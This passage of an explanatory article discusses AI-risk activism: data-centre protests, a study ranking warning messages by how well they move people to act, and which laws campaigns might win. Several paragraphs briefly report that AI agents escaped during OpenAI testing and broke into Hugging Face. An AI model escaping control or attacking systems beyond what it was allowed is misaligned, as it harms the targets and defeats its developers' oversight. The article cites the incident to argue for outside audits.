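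Customers can see when a chatbot gives bad answers and leave, but they can't see whether the company tests its models safely. The same problem came up with encryption, where Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called on Microsoft and Slack to be open about their protections so that customers could choose. A boycott of a careful company could also send its customers to a careless one.

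Far fewer people take these steps than say they worry. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. Trippenbach and colleagues estimate that the two groups they consider easiest to mobilise contain 51 million people in the five countries. Even if every signature had come from those groups, only about one member in 500 would have signed, though signing takes less effort than almost any other political act.

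### What blocking a data centre achieves

Protest has had its clearest results against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The research project Data Center Watch (2025) counted 142 local groups opposing them in 24 American states between May 2024 and March 2025. Over the same period, $18 billion worth of projects were stopped and another $46 billion worth were delayed amid local opposition, though developers sometimes had other reasons too.

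This is partly because the target is close by. A town council can refuse a building permit, and 50 angry residents can fill its meeting room. The residents know what they will get if they win, but someone who writes to a senator about rogue AI agents seldom does. It is harder to tell which of the risks that people name are reduced by the protest.

- Noise, water use and strain on the local electricity supply: it prevents these for the residents. If the company builds elsewhere, another town gets them.
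- Damage to the climate: it helps only if the company builds less in total or uses cleaner power at the new site.
- Lost jobs: it has almost no effect, because an employer can replace clerks using computers in another state. The town also loses the construction work.
- Cloned voices and wrong medical answers: it has almost no effect, since criminals and chatbots can use existing computers.
- Loss of control: it helps only if enough projects fail to slow the whole industry, and if companies or governments use the extra time to make AI safer.

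The last effect could be small even if the protests spread. If they stopped a tenth of planned computing capacity and companies built four fifths of that somewhere else, total capacity would be 2% lower than planned. If capacity is growing by 50% a year, the industry would make up the difference in about 18 days. These numbers are illustrative. A national limit would do far more, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county.

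The settlement the protesters would accept also shows what their protest is about. If quieter fans and a payment towards the power grid would satisfy them, their concern is the neighbourhood, which is a good reason to protest. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI shouldn't count on that protest to reduce the risk. She might still gain from joining, since she would meet people who know how to organise and which councillors listen.

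### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings might persuade people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, in different combinations.

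Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst equally often.

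This method compares messages only with one another, not with sending no message. Suppose that 2% of people would sign a petition without any message, and that four messages would raise this to 10%, 9%, 8% and 7%. The fourth would lose every comparison, even though it would more than triple the number of signatures. Warnings of catastrophe changed people's opinions in earlier experiments, so last place here doesn't show that talking about extinction has no effect. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

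Trippenbach's result also depends on the choice of themes. The American survey *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked about eight possible effects of AI, and people worried most about fake pictures and recordings that could manipulate an election, with almost 40% extremely concerned. Calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second. Trippenbach's six themes included neither elections nor fraud, so jobs and children came out ahead without being compared with two themes that might have rivalled them.

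The researchers work for organisations with an interest in campaigns. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. An agency is likely to find that the public needs better messages. But the researchers write that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so the poor score for extinction probably wasn't the result they wanted.

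The explanation for the ranking is less certain than the ranking itself. The researchers suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these ideas on AI, and the evidence on messages that mention death is unclear in general. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move the public, which they attribute to many viewers remembering the Second World War and everyone having seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, extinction warnings may become more persuasive as people see AI systems do alarming things. This test took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it doesn't capture any effect of that incident.

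### The wrong law

Trippenbach and colleagues themselves fear that campaigns about nearby harms could end in age limits, parental controls or symbolic bans that calm the public without giving anybody the power to oversee AI companies. If a campaign about children led a legislature to set a minimum age for chatbots, for example, parents might be relieved and the subject might drop out of the news, while nothing changed in the laboratories where companies test their most capable models.

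They hope instead that outrage about one harm will produce rules that also work against others. A law passed because of chatbot-related suicides could require safety tests before release, outside audits, legal liability and protection for employees who report dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but call the comparison a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

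The details of such a law determine whether it covers the severe risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a product would have come too late. A test of how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers wouldn't have found the problem either. Outside audits could have helped if the auditors were allowed to inspect the company's testing, and protection for employees covers whatever they see.

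A mother who writes to her representative because she is worried about her son's chatbot can ask for an age limit. She can also ask that outside inspectors be allowed to examine models before release, including while the company is still testing them. This adds one sentence to her letter, and she can want it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.
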